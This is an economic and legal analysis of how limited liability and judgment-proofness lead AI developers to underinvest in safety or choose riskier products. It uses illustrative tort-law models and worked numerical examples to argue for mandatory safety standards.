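# Limited liability, risk-taking by AI developers, and the case for mandatory safety standards

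## What developers, users and strangers stand to gain and lose

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. When a company harms someone and cannot pay, the victim generally has no claim on the owners' houses and savings. Economists and lawyers have long studied whether this rule, together with the fact that nobody can pay more than they own, leads companies to take too many risks at other people's expense. The question now arises for companies that develop advanced AI models, because a model can do damage far from the people who build it and pay for it. One proposed remedy is a mandatory safety standard, which a developer must meet whether or not any harm occurs.

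*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), in discussing how American courts might treat AI developers, describes a case in which a developer releases a general-purpose model with weak safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm. The worm does millions of dollars of damage, and the criminal could not have written it without the model. Suppose instead that the worm spreads through hospitals, banks and shipping firms and does $100 billion of damage, while the developer can pay only $20 billion, counting all its assets and insurance. Both numbers are illustrative. The $20 billion is about the size of damages bill that insurers could feasibly cover in whole or large part, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The $100 billion is not an estimate of any real attack.

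Until the worm appears, the developer earns revenue, its shareholders own something valuable, and its users have a tool worth more to them than they pay for it. The criminal also gains, and spends little. *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (InternetUA, 2026) describes an attacker who used commercially available models to break into more than a hundred corporate websites, at an estimated few tens of dollars per successful break-in. The hospitals and shipping firms took no part in these bargains, yet they still bear $80 billion of the loss if a court orders the developer to pay for everything, and probably all of it if the court decides that the criminal alone is responsible.

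Nothing on this scale has happened, but smaller attacks are common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 incidents reported since January 2023 in which AI use is at least plausible, including 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that no incident had yet threatened a developer's existence but that one could well do so, as 정 (2026) reported in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*.

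When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic incident could harm the public and cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages were devoted to risk factors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing covered little of the risk to everyone else. This is roughly what one should expect, since the disclosure rules concern what could hurt shareholders. Harm to outsiders matters in such a filing to the extent that it also hurts the company, for instance through "regulatory intervention,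 or reputational harm".

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

External harm is harm that falls on people other than the developer and its customers and that the product's price does not reflect. Strangers are considered separately from customers because customers have some power to make a company careful without help from the law.

The legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who know the risks of products compare their full prices, meaning the market price plus the losses the customer expects to bear. Say a firm pays $1 million a year for an AI coding agent and expects it to destroy $200,000 worth of data. The full price is $1.2 million. A rival that charges $1.05 million for an agent without this fault is cheaper, so the careful developer wins the contract without a lawsuit.

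How fully the price reflects harm to customers depends on what customers know. If they know only the average risk across the industry, no single developer can charge more for being careful, and in Shavell's model none of them spends anything on care. If customers also underestimate the average, they buy too much of the product. AI customers can probably judge some risks better than others. A firm can measure how often a coding agent botches the firm's routine tasks, but it will struggle to judge the chance of a rare disaster. So the price reflects part of the harm to customers.

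The hospital in the worm case is not a customer of the developer, so it cannot take its business elsewhere. No customer's full price includes the hospital's losses, and paying users have little reason to spend more on safeguards that protect it. Some would even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. In principle the hospital could pay the developer to be careful, much as a factory's neighbour in Shavell's example might pay for a $100 smoke scrubber to avoid $1,000 of pollution damage. But a worm has millions of possible victims, and they do not know who they are.

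Business leaders disagree about whether model developers should bear more responsibility for AI-aided attacks. InternetUA reported that at a conference in New York in late 2026, the head of the food company Kraft Heinz said they should, while a Google representative compared the issue to blaming computer makers for crimes committed with computers. The head of the delivery company UPS stressed that companies must also protect the data they collect. Economic theory offers some support for this point, because a victim who expects full compensation regardless of its precautions has no financial reason to take any.

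### Care, activity level and product choice

A developer can affect the risk to strangers through three kinds of decision, which concern care, activity level and product choice. Care is spending or effort that makes a given activity safer. For example, before releasing its model, the developer could pay specialists to try to make it write a worm, and then block the methods that worked. Activity level is whether, and how much, a company engages in a risky activity, for example whether it sells a model that can find flaws in other people's software, and to how many users. Product choice is the choice between a safer and a riskier product or line of development, such as between a coding assistant that waits for a person to approve each change and an agent that logs into other computers and acts by itself. These categories sometimes overlap. Keeping a model on the developer's own servers, instead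 of publishing it for anyone to download, could count as care or as product choice.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and its effect on these decisions depends on the rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates the effect of each rule with an accident that causes a loss of 100, which can be read as the worm's $100 billion. The example's probabilities keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of actual AI risk.

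| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on care ($bn) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of the accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm ($bn) | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost to society ($bn) | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Expected harm is the chance of an accident, p(x), multiplied by the harm it would cause, h, where x is the cost of care. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible, which here means moderate care. Moving to high care would cost another $3 billion and prevent only $2 billion of expected harm.

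A developer that cares only about profit and faces no liability spends nothing on care, because care brings it no return. Under strict liability, the bottom row becomes the developer's own expected cost, so it chooses moderate care. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court requires moderate care. A developer that spends $3 billion then owes nothing even if the worm strikes, while one that spends nothing faces expected damages of $15 billion.

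Strict liability and negligence have different effects on activity level, which here means whether the developer releases the model. Suppose that release is worth $8 billion to the developer and its users together. Since it costs society at least $13 billion, the developer ought to hold the model back, and under strict liability it would. Under negligence, it would spend $3 billion on care and release the model for the $8 billion gain, leaving strangers with an expected loss of $10 billion. Shavell attributes this to courts mostly defining negligence by care alone, perhaps because they would find it hard to determine the right amount of an activity. Product choice plausibly raises the same difficulty, since a court can compare two agents' safeguards more easily than it can decide whether a company should have built an agent at all.

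Negligence is the ordinary rule in American law, and it is hard for a victim to prove. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer's precautions fell short and that this failure caused the loss. The outcome would depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, according to the legal experts whose views 정 summarised. The developer might also argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates this defence and would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that a developer could not escape liability when anyone can defeat its safeguards.

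Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. AI development could conceivably join the list, although van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts hesitate to extend it. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that AI development belongs on the list. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source development.

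### Why the law limits what owners can lose

The calculation above applies to a developer that can pay $100 billion. The developer in the worm case has $20 billion, and its shareholders do not have to pay the rest.

There is a good reason to protect shareholders. A teacher with $5,000 of a company's shares cannot supervise its engineers. If the company's victims could take the teacher's house, the teacher would be unwise to buy shares without watching the managers closely, and would also want to know whether the other shareholders could pay their part of a large bill. Limited liability removes these worries, which lets a company raise money from many thousands of small investors who know nothing about one another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) reports that limited liability is commonly seen as a kind of subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society at large. It also notes that several legal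 doctrines can still hold the owners liable.

The company itself may have to pay its victims everything it has. Payments to victims therefore have two limits, one set by law for the owners and the other by the company's own resources. Abolishing limited liability would raise the total available to victims, but that total would still be finite. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for harm that a court may hold it liable for. Economists usually combine the two limits in their models and use "limited liability" for any cap on what the injurer pays. A developer that the courts never hold liable is the extreme case, with a cap of zero.

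Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, further harm makes no difference to its finances. A developer worth $20 billion loses $20 billion whether its worm does $30 billion of damage or $300 billion. The result may be moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A bank that lends to the developer can charge more interest to cover the risk of not being repaid. A hospital harmed by the worm had no chance to charge for its risk, so it helps to subsidize the developer without having agreed to.

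### Rules that act before harm

Liability influences developers through the expectation that they will have to pay for damage after it happens, whereas safety standards, mandatory testing and approval apply earlier. A standard might require the developer to install safeguards of a given strength against requests for malicious code. Mandatory testing would require it to let evaluators try to produce a worm with the model before release or during a limited release. Under an approval system, the developer would need a regulator's permission to release the model or keep it available. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a confined trial, then uses the trial's results to allow or refuse public release.

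These rules still rely on penalties, but a developer incurs them by breaching the standard, whether or not a disaster follows. A regulator that finds safeguards missing can impose a fine the developer is able to pay, years before anyone writes a worm. The drawback is that the regulator has to know more than a court would. A court applying strict liability needs to establish what the harm was and who caused it, while a regulator writing a standard has to judge in advance which precautions work and whether they are worth their cost, usually with less information than the developers have.

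Governments can use both liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts, by default, treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance counts in the developer's favour but does not prove that it took enough care. They regard liability as a useful complement to regulation, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

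### The argument for mandatory standards

The case for mandatory standards that starts from limited liability has five premises.

1. A developer's losses have a ceiling. It could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm so large that it could exceed the company's assets and insurance, and neither the company nor its owners would pay for the excess.
2. The ceiling changes behaviour. Developers take less care, do more of the risky activity or choose riskier products than they would if they bore the whole loss.
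3. Other restraints, such as reputation, pressure from customers and staff, and the consciences of the people in charge, do not make up the difference.
4. Reforms of liability, such as compulsory insurance or larger damages awards, cannot fully repair the incentive.
5. Standards that real governments can write and enforce reduce the harm by enough to be worth their cost.

If all five hold, governments should impose mandatory safety standards on AI developers.

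The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first depends largely on law and company accounts, and for the same worm it may be true of a small developer and false of a very rich one. The second does not automatically follow from the first, because a developer's founders may dread a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to damages, or may think one so unlikely that they would behave the same way if their liability had no ceiling. Someone could also accept the first four premises and still oppose standards because they think regulators would choose the wrong precautions or slow down useful work for little gain in safety.

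Van der Merwe and colleagues give another reason for mandatory standards, one that would hold even if every developer could pay for any harm it caused. Liability influences a company through its own estimate of the risk, so the companies keenest to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. A common standard would bind every company regardless of its estimate.

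## The judgment-proof problem: harm larger than a company can pay for

The premise that capping a company's losses changes its behaviour rests on economic theory that began in the 1980s. Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), worked out how much care injurers take when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), added liability insurance and separated the decision to be careful from the decision to engage in a risky activity at all. Many later papers start from Shavell's model and change one of its assumptions.

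### Too little care and too much risky activity

As before, x is the cost of care and p(x) the chance of an accident. Let L be the loss an accident would cause and y the injurer's assets, which are smaller than L. More care lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Society's total cost, x + p(x)L, is therefore lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

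−p′(x)L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident for each extra dollar of care. Under strict liability the injurer owes L but can pay only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and stops spending when

−p′(x)y = 1

Suppose a company's assets are a tenth of the harm it could cause. At the level of care that is best for society, the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of expected harm but saves the company only ten cents in expected liability, so the company will spend much less than that level requires. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if they are small enough it takes none.

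The same gap affects whether the injurer engages in the activity at all. If the activity brings the injurer a benefit b, society gains only when b exceeds x + p(x)L, but the injurer goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. Shavell describes an electricity company with assets of $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses, just because it could never pay more than $100 million. The two errors also make each other worse, because a company that spends too little on care makes the plant more dangerous and so less likely to be worth building for society.

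### A trillion-dollar example

Suppose an AI developer's product would earn $8 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to strangers. The developer has $100 billion at stake, and the courts apply strict liability. A $2 billion safety measure would halve the chance of the disaster. These round numbers are meant to make the arithmetic easy and are not a forecast.

| $bn | Release without the measure | Release with the measure |
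|---|---|---|
| Profit before any liability | 8 | 6 |
| Developer's expected liability | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Developer's expected gain** | **7** | **5.5** |
| Expected harm to strangers | 10 | 5 |
| **Society's expected gain** | **−2** | **1** |

Society does best if the developer buys the measure and releases the product. Releasing it without the measure is worse for society than not releasing it at all. But the developer prefers to skip the measure, because it would pay $2 billion to reduce its own expected liability by only $0.5 billion. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose.

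The example assumes that the developer is risk neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $1 billion. It also assumes that the developer's profit equals the product's benefit to society. This is probably wrong, since users usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If they gained an extra $3 billion, society would have a net gain of $1 billion even without the safety measure. The developer should still buy the measure, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm for $2 billion, however much the product is worth.

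The calculation also assumes that victims cannot reach the $8 billion profit, perhaps because the company has already paid it out to shareholders. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, notes that injurers generally take more care if their gains are available to victims. That would make little difference here. With $108 billion at stake instead of $100 billion, the measure would save the developer $0.54 billion, still far less than it costs.

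The probability of disaster matters more. If it were above 4%, halving it would save the developer more than $2 billion, and the developer would buy the measure out of self-interest alone. If it were below 0.4%, the measure would not be worth its cost even to society. The limit on losses therefore distorts the decision about care only between these two figures, although that is a wide range when nobody knows the true probability. Above 4%, the limit can still distort the decision to release the product. At a probability of 5%, the developer would buy the measure, release the product and expect to gain $3.5 billion, while society would expect to lose $19 billion.

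### What changes under negligence

Now suppose courts apply a negligence rule and count the $2 billion measure as part of reasonable care. A developer that buys it owes nothing if the disaster happens, while one that doesn't expects to lose 1% of what it has at stake. The measure is therefore worth buying for any developer with at least $200 billion at stake, compared with $400 billion under strict liability. Shavell explains that negligence gives a stronger incentive because proper care removes the injurer's liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

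The developer with $100 billion still would not buy the safety measure, because it would pay $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. A negligence rule gives companies more reason to take precautions if they could pay for a fair part of the harm, but it does not help much with companies that could pay for only a small part.

Even this advantage depends on how courts treat causation. The measure cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so half of the disasters that might follow a careless release would also have followed a careful one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless injurer can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. If the developer could always show this when it was true, carelessness would cost it only 0.5% of its assets in expectation, and it would again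 buy the measure only if it had at least $400 billion in assets. In a real trial it might be very hard to tell whether a particular disaster would have happened anyway, so the outcome could depend on which side has to prove it.

Negligence also remains weak at controlling activity levels. A developer with $200 billion would buy the measure and release any product that earns more than $2 billion, although release costs society $7 billion. Shavell notes that a lack of assets worsens this problem. The developer with $100 billion would ignore the legal standard and release any product that earns more than $1 billion, although release then costs society $10 billion.

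### Why the developer does not buy insurance

Insurance could in principle correct the developer's incentives. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $1 trillion for a premium equal to its expected payout, and can check whether the developer has installed the safety measure. The premium would be $10 billion without the measure and $5 billion with it. The insured developer would buy the measure, release the product and keep $1 billion, which equals society's expected gain.

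But the developer expects to make $7 billion if it stays uninsured, so it will not buy the policy. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Partial cover would also leave it worse off. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If they buy $1,000 of cover for a fair premium of $100, they expect to pay $1,090, because they would still lose everything they have left in an accident and the insurer's money would go to the victim.

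In Shavell's 1986 model, risk-averse injurers under strict liability buy no insurance if their assets are below a certain level, because they have too little to protect. Above that level they buy full cover, provided that insurers can observe how careful they are. The companies that would leave victims to bear the largest share of the harm are therefore the least likely to insure voluntarily, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

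### Safety spending that uses up the victims' money

Shavell's model treats care as an effort that costs no money, like a driver's attention to the road. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a two-pocket model, as if the injurer paid for care from one pocket and compensated victims from another. The model also fits a company whose liability is capped by statute at a fixed sum. A one-pocket model fits better when an AI developer can pay only as much as its assets allow, because the money it spends on safety researchers, outside testers and computing is money that victims could otherwise claim.

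This change can reverse the basic result. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that an injurer who pays for care with money and might go bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the reason. If a company spends a dollar on care and an accident then bankrupts it, it has one dollar less to hand over to its victims. It would have lost that dollar anyway, so the spending costs it something only if no accident happens. A dollar of care therefore has an expected cost to the company of 1 − p(x) dollars, and the company stops spending when

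−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)

Both sides are smaller than in society's condition. The left side is smaller because the company has less to lose than the victims do, which discourages care, while the right side is smaller because victims in effect subsidise the spending, which encourages care. The equation implies that the company overspends on care only if the assets it has left after paying for care are greater than (1 − p(x))L.

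For a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the company would need to have about $990 billion left, and the developer has only $100 billion. Buying the $2 billion measure would leave it with $98 billion to lose, which would lower its expected liability by a further $10 million. That saving is trivial because the measure is already $1.5 billion too expensive for the developer.

Economists have disagreed about how much overspending matters. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest argue that it might occur even when an accident is very unlikely and care costs little relative to the harm. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, reply that the result needs quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even when they hold. Their reply seems right for rare catastrophes, at least about the subsidy. When the probability of an accident is low, overspending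 can occur only at companies whose assets almost match the harm.

The subsidy can also change which liability rule works better. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that when care costs money, a judgment-proof corporation takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach a similar result for companies that take too little care, if the negligence rule excuses harm that would have happened anyway. Under such a rule, a company pays victims less often, so it recovers less of its safety spending from them. In the trillion-dollar example, the two rules differ by only about half a cent per dollar spent on care, so the difference should not affect the choice between them.

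### Measures that limit the damage

The safety measure in the example makes a disaster less likely, but other measures make one less severe. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) contrasts a ship's navigation equipment, which helps to prevent a wreck, with its lifeboats, which save people after one. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code is like installing navigation equipment. Having a team that notices a spreading attack and cuts off the attacker's access to the model is more like carrying lifeboats.

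A company gains nothing from measures that make a disaster less harmful, such as lifeboats, if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest illustrate this with an injurer who has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If taking less precaution raises the harm from 120 to 240, the victims' expected loss doubles from 12 to 24, but the injurer still expects to pay 10 because it can pay at most 100.

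Suppose the developer could instead spend its $2 billion on a measure that leaves the chance of disaster at 1% but halves the harm to $500 billion. This measure is as valuable to society as the original, since it also prevents $5 billion of expected harm, but it saves the developer nothing, whereas the original saved it at least $0.5 billion. Under strict liability, a developer would need $700 billion in assets before it bought the measure. It would then expect to lose $7 billion without the measure and the same amount with it, from the $2 billion price and $5 billion in expected damages.

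The table gives the amount a developer must have at stake before it buys each measure.

| | Measure halves the chance | Measure halves the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400bn | $700bn |
| Negligence | $200bn | $200bn |
| Negligence, with no liability for harm that would have happened anyway | $400bn | $200bn |

The case for a negligence rule is stronger for measures that limit damage. A developer that skipped such a measure could at best argue that $500 billion of the harm was unavoidable. It would still be liable for the other $500 billion, which would bankrupt it if it had only $200 billion. A developer with only $100 billion to lose, however, buys neither measure under any of these rules.

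Dari Mattiacci and de Geest identify another way a company might overspend. It could skimp on lifeboats and then spend too much on navigation equipment, because every wreck would take all its assets. In their model, this happens only if the company's assets exceed the harm that would remain after proper spending on damage limitation. If that remaining harm were $500 billion, a developer with $100 billion would neglect both accident prevention and damage limitation.

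Many AI safety measures reduce both the chance and the size of a harm. If a developer first releases a model to a small group of trusted users, criminals are less likely to get hold of it, and the developer has fewer users to deal with if something goes wrong. For spending that has both effects, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that overspending can occur only if the last dollar of proper care reduces the size of the harm by less than a dollar. Overspending therefore seems unlikely when a few billion dollars might prevent hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

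A developer might also pay less than the full harm because the court blames the criminal alone, or because the victims never discover which model the criminal used. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the chance of escaping liability affects incentives differently from a shortage of money. For example, one developer might be able to pay the full $1 trillion but have only a 50% chance of being held liable, while another would certainly be held liable but has only $500 billion. Without any safety measure, both have an expected liability of $5 billion. The richer developer would buy the measure that halves the harm, because it would save $2.5 billion in expected damages, but the poorer one would save nothing. A developer that has too little money and might also escape liability has even less reason to be careful. If the developer with $100 billion had a 50% chance of escaping liability, the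 original measure would save it only $0.25 billion.

### Developers who dislike risk

A risk-averse developer would pay more than $1 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that when injurers are risk-averse, some who cannot pay for all the harm take more care than some who can. An injurer that cannot pay in full has more to lose in an accident as it gets richer, so it becomes more careful. Once it can pay in full, further wealth doesn't increase the amount it would owe, and the same loss matters less to a richer injurer, so it may become less careful.

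In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more. The result therefore concerns injurers who could pay for nearly all of the harm, and it compares their care with that of richer injurers, not with the level that would be best for society. It does not suggest that a company able to pay for a tenth of the harm will be careful enough.

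It is also unclear how far risk aversion applies to AI companies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan consider risk neutrality a defensible assumption for firms, though less so for individuals. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little if one collapses, but a founder whose whole fortune is in the developer could be ruined. Only strong risk aversion would change the founder's decision in the example. The measure costs $2 billion and removes half of a 1% chance of ruin, so the founder would pay for it only if losing the $100 billion company seemed at least as bad as a $400 billion loss would seem to someone neutral about risk.

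## Why limited losses favour riskier products

People who worry about AI developers' incentives often conflate the claim that developers take too little care with their chosen product and the claim that they choose the wrong product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the first claim, observing that companies have less reason to invest in safety measures if the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is also about care. It models a developer that sells other firms access to an AI model. These firms will pay more for a safer model because unsafe ones cost them money. The paper examines how much the developer spends on making a given model safer, not whether it should have built something else.

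A developer could take proper care with a product but still choose the wrong product to build. For example, it might thoroughly test an autonomous agent when an assistant that waits for a person's approval would have been nearly as useful and far less dangerous. The explanation of why limited losses distort this choice comes from corporate finance, where the people at risk were lenders.

### Risk-shifting

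Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company by putting in a little of their own money and borrowing the rest. Part of their answer is that lenders would refuse. An owner who put in $10,000 and borrowed $100 million would want to choose projects with a huge payoff and a small chance of success, because the owner would keep most of the gains while the lenders bore most of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

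Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and must choose between a steady project that will certainly pay $120 million and a gamble that pays either $200 million or nothing, with equal chances. The gamble is worth $100 million on average, $20 million less than the steady project, but the owners prefer it. The steady project leaves them $20 million after they repay the debt, while the gamble leaves them $100 million half of the time, or $50 million on average. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $100 million to $50 million. The owners therefore gain $30 million on average, which is the $50 million the lenders lose minus the $20 million reduction in total value.

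If V is the company's final value and D is its debt, the owners receive max(V − D, 0). This is the payoff of a call option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can in effect buy the company back from the lenders for D, or leave it to them if it is worth less than that. An option becomes more valuable as the outcome becomes more uncertain, because its holder gains from better results and loses nothing extra from worse ones. Jensen and Meckling use this to show that when two projects have the same total value, the owners' shares are worth more if the company chooses the one with the wider spread of outcomes.

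Lenders who expect the owners to gamble can protect themselves by paying less for the company's debt, which passes the expected cost to the owners. They can also write restrictions into the loan, although Jensen and Meckling point out that complete protection would require rules covering most of what the managers do. The economists Fama and Miller had thought the conflict was probably unimportant in practice, but Jensen and Meckling replied that this was a question for evidence.

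Like lenders, the strangers whom an AI developer might harm bear the losses it cannot pay, but they never agreed to take that risk. Because the developer's losses are capped, the amount it expects to pay depends on how likely and how large the possible harms are, even when the expected harm is the same. Suppose one product has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and another has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion in both cases. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion expects to pay $10 billion if it builds the first product, but only $1 billion if it builds the second. Limited liability therefore favours rare and enormous risks, which are also the hardest to learn about from experience.

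Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model an AI firm's payoff as a convex function of society's, so the firm receives a larger share of society's gains than it bears of society's losses. They call such firms "risk-seeking", though this does not require anyone at the firm to like risk. They assume this convexity rather than deriving it from limited liability, but a cap on damages is enough to produce it.

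### A safe product in the trillion-dollar example

The developer in the trillion-dollar example had only one product. It would earn $8 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion measure would halve that chance. Suppose the developer could instead build a product that would earn $5.8 billion and could not cause a catastrophe. The risky product might be the autonomous agent, and the safe one the assistant that waits for approval. The developer has enough engineers and computing power for only one. As before, it has $100 billion at stake and the courts apply strict liability.

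| $bn | Risky product without the measure | Risky product with the measure | Safe product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before any liability | 8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Expected harm to strangers | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Developer's expected liability | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer's expected gain** | **7** | **5.5** | **5.8** |
| **Society's expected gain** | **−2** | **1** | **5.8** |

The developer chooses the risky product without the measure, which is the worst of the three options for society. Strangers would bear $9 billion of expected harm without compensation, compared with $4.5 billion if the developer bought the measure and nothing if it built the safe product. They therefore subsidise the developer more when its choice is more dangerous. Compared with building the safe product, the developer gains $1.2 billion and strangers lose $9 billion, so society as a whole loses $7.8 billion. The risky product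 is better for the developer only if it can skip the measure. With the measure, it would bring the developer less than the safe product.

The risky product earns an extra $2.2 billion and costs the developer 1% of whatever it has at stake, so the developer switches to the safe product once it has more than $220 billion to lose. Liability can therefore lead a developer to the right choice even if it could pay for less than a quarter of the harm, but this depends on the safe product being nearly as profitable as the risky one. If the safe product earned only $3 billion, society would still be $2 billion better off with it than with the best version of the risky one, but the developer would need more than $600 billion at stake before it chose the safe product.

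Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two competing lines of technology whose harms are uncertain, and finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The example suggests that such a result depends crucially on how much the developer can pay. Under strict liability, a developer with $250 billion chooses the best of the three options, while one with $100 billion still chooses the worst.

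A negligence rule works less well. Suppose the developer has $300 billion at stake and the courts count the measure as reasonable care. It would expect to gain $5 billion from the risky product without the measure, $6 billion with it and $5.8 billion from the safe product. So it adopts the measure but still builds the risky product, and society gains $1 billion instead of the $5.8 billion it would have gained from the safe one. The developer would make the same choice with $10 trillion at stake, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing after a disaster.

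Once there is a safe alternative, strict liability is a better rule than negligence for every developer with more than $220 billion. Negligence looked better when the only question was whether the developer would buy the measure. A court could fix this weakness in the negligence rule only by making the harder judgement that building the risky product was itself negligent.

### Developers that are in debt or losing money

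A company that borrows still holds the cash, so borrowing alone does not reduce what its owners have at stake. Their stake shrinks when the company pays that cash out to shareholders or spends it on something that victims cannot claim. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes New York taxi owners who borrowed so heavily against their operating licences that injured pedestrians could collect little.

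In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence, which brings in a further $200 in cash, and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender has the first claim on the licence, an accident victim can collect only the $200, and the entrepreneur expects to make $180. If the victim's claim came first, the lender would charge more interest to cover its risk and the entrepreneur would expect to make $150, so the extra $30 comes at the victims' expense. An AI developer could likewise pledge its chips and data centres to lenders, which might leave little for anyone else to collect even if the company had large assets.

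Owners have a further reason to gamble when the developer may be unable to repay its debts. Suppose it has no other assets and owes its lenders $7 billion next year. The safe product would earn $5.8 billion, all for the lenders. The risky product would earn $8 billion and leave the owners $1 billion unless the disaster happened, so they would choose it. The lenders would also prefer it, because it has a 99% chance of repaying them in full. Lenders restrain owners from gambling with the lenders' money, but here most of the potential losses would fall on other people.

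*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because its profits are too low or because it owes too much in damages. When it fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If they mainly fear damages, they may protect those profits by taking more care than is efficient. If they mainly fear low profits, they take even less care than in Shavell's basic model. Many AI start-ups probably fear low profits more, because investors may abandon a start-up that falls behind its rivals long before any rare disaster could bankrupt it. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this, as participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more than those who were ahead.

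### Less reason to look for danger

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows how risky its products are. In practice, it would have to spend money to find out. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a firm that can divert resources from innovation to investigating a product's potential harm before launch. In this model, fines alone are generally not enough to make the firm and the regulator behave efficiently, partly because they discourage the firm from investigating.

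Limited losses also weaken the developer's motive to investigate risks. Suppose the risky product is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, so that the average chance is still 1%. If a perfect test could show which is true, society would want the developer to build the risky product if it is harmless and the safe product otherwise, for an average gain of $6.9 billion. Without the test, the best choice for society is the safe product, which is worth $5.8 billion, so the test is worth $1.1 billion to society.

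The test is worth nothing to a developer with $100 billion at stake, because the developer would build the risky product whatever the result. A bad result would reduce its expected gain from that product to $6 billion, which is still more than the $5.8 billion it would expect from the alternative.

### Overconfidence and the winner's curse

A developer might also choose the risky product because its founders underestimate the danger. Suppose it could pay the full $1 trillion, but the founders believe the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%. They expect to pay $1 billion in damages if they skip the measure and $0.5 billion if they buy it. These are the figures in the table, so they make the same choice as a developer that estimates the risk correctly but can lose only $100 billion. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether limited losses or a wrong estimate had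 caused it.

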